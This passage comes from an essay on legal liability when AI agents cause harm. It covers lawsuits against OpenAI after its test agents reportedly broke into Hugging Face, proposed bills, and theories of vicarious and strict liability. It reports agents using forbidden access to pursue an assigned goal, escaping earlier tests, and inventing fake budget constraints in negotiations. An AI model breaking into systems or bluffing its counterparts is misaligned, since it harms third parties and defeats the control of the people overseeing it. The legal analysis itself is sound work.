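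LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, the rule from AB 316 that took effect in January 2026 and stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. But if "knowingly" is part of the wrong, LASST still has to prove that OpenAI knew, and OpenAI can deny this without blaming the AI.

Another difficulty is that LASST was not the victim. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided "somebody" should sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not. The group is suing under the state's unfair competition law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the incident. The court may find this insufficient, in which case it would not consider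 what OpenAI knew.

LASST wants injunctions rather than damages. One would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" gaining unauthorised access to computers, directly or through its agents. If its agents later broke into another system, OpenAI could presumably say again that it had not known. An order to keep certain safeguards in place would be easier to enforce, because a judge could check for them.

National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) says that Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party.

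California's own suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, depends even less on intention. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges unfair competition, which includes misleading the public about safety, and a public nuisance, on the ground that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Neither claim requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face.

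In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a good complaint about fairness, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that the attack was foreseeable, since a reasonable lab would expect a danger that every lab has identified. However, the labs identified some of that danger only after July, and nobody should judge what was foreseeable in June by what everyone knew in November. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI itself reported the 80 incidents and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. By mid-November no court had ruled on any of the state's claims.

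Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the federal hacking statute to "AI agent operators". Such a law would probably not cover the July break-in if an operator still had to intend the access. If recklessness were enough, prosecutors could focus on the decision to restart the tests.

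Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make AI developers liable in some civil claims, however careful they had been. This would apply when an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, and neither the user nor anyone who adapted the model intended it or was negligent. A delivery manager who had taken reasonable care would not have to pay, but the company that wrote the route-planning program might.

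### Employees, bouncers and wild animals

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and instructed them carefully. Weil thinks this rule would have settled the Hugging Face case if a human employee had broken in to cheat on an internal exercise. The rule does not apply to the agents, because the law does not treat an AI system as an employee or as someone who can commit a wrong.

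If the law did treat AI systems in this way, liability would depend on whether the system was pursuing the end it had been given. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who works the door too roughly and breaks a customer's arm, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were like the first bouncer, since they used forbidden means to pursue the end they had been given. An agent that followed some aim of its own would be like the second. Plan 4 is also like the first bouncer's case. Under this rule, the employer is liable for means it never intended, and even for means it had forbidden.

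Without vicarious liability, a victim has to prove negligence, and Weil doubts this would be easy. Nobody has settled what reasonable care means in testing such models, and the developer holds most of the evidence. In July, he thought OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless. The allegation that agents had already escaped in May weakens that judgment.

Weil would prefer *strict liability*, under which people pay for certain harms they cause, however careful they were. It already applies to blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals, because these remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care. A court would not need to consider what OpenAI foresaw. The drawback is that a developer that took every sensible precaution would pay the same damages as one that took none, although the careful developer would probably have to pay less often. Weil also concedes that damages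 do not deter a company from risking a disaster too large for it to pay for. Weil suggests compulsory insurance and punitive damages, though some risks are too big to insure.

### Risky agents or useful attributions

Two pairs of legal scholars have proposed more general ways of dealing with the missing intention. In "The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin note that many legal rules depend on what someone intended. If AI programs have no intentions, firms could escape these rules by giving the work to programs. The law already deals with actors that lack intentions, either by ascribing an intention to them, for instance by presuming that they intend the foreseeable results of their actions, or by holding them to an objective standard such as reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin apply such standards to the people and companies behind the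 program, who they argue should not owe less care because they used a program instead of a person.

Gervais and Nay think courts need to be less concerned with whether intentions are real. They describe legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a description of a mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who signed a contract to sell his farm later said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and behaviour had reasonably suggested that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat what an AI system does as intentional for particular legal purposes, and then attribute it to the people or companies behind the system.

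Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to show that AI systems behave in ways that courts usually treat as evidence of intention. In 50 trials, an AI agent had to set up a working server while files went missing and permissions failed. The agent often changed its methods but never swapped its goal for an easier one. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, pairs of agents invented budget limits and cost pressures that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay argue that people who deploy such systems can now less easily claim that they didn't know what to expect.

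The second experiment supports this more than the first does. A manager who had read about the negotiations would have some reason to expect bluffing from a similar program. But when the server agents could not get past an obstacle, some gave up and said why, the opposite of what happened in July. An AI coding tool designed and ran both experiments and did the first evaluation of the results, with little human steering.

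The two pairs disagree partly about words. Both hold humans and companies liable, and neither wants to put a program on trial. In a civil case over Hugging Face, Ayres and Balkin would most naturally ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care. Gervais and Nay could say the agents' access was intentional under the hacking law and attribute it to OpenAI, which had set them the task.

Where legislators are free to choose, the objective standard seems clearer because it doesn't require pretending that anyone intended the outcome. But judges cannot delete the word "intentionally" from a statute, and Gervais and Nay offer them a way to apply it. Their approach risks making "intended" mean little more than "attributable". The drivers might hear that their manager intentionally deprived them of rest and draw a conclusion about the manager's character that the court never reached.

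Gervais and Nay see this danger in criminal law, where a conviction expresses blame. They would examine the human decision to deploy, asking whether the person consciously took an unjustifiable risk or deliberately avoided finding out about it, rather than attribute a guilty mind to the machine or transfer one from it to a person. They also suggest endangerment offences, which would punish people for deploying a badly controlled system whether or not it caused harm. Two managers who took the same risk would then have committed the same offence, even if only one of them had an accident. Their approach would not help prosecutors prove intentional access, though, because recklessness in deploying the agents is not an intention to enter anyone's computer.

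The delivery firm's position is less unusual than OpenAI's because a person is driving the van. Suppose again that a van kills a child on the school street and that the manager never considered any danger there.

| Charge or claim | What the prosecutor or family must prove | Likely to succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Murder, against the manager | Purpose, or practical certainty of death | No |
| Manslaughter, against the manager | Awareness of a substantial risk | No |
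| Negligent homicide, against the manager | Gross failure to notice a substantial risk | Only if the danger was very obvious |
| Negligence, against the firm | Lack of reasonable care in planning the routes | Yes, if a reasonable firm would have checked the map |
| Vicarious liability, against the firm | Careless driving in the course of the driver's work | Yes, if the driver was careless |

The family could therefore win damages from the firm without anyone deciding what the manager intended. If the driver was careless, nobody would need to ask what the manager knew either. The driver may well have been careless from tiredness after a morning without a break. The firm would then pay for an accident that its own plan had made more likely, but the court might find only the driver at fault.
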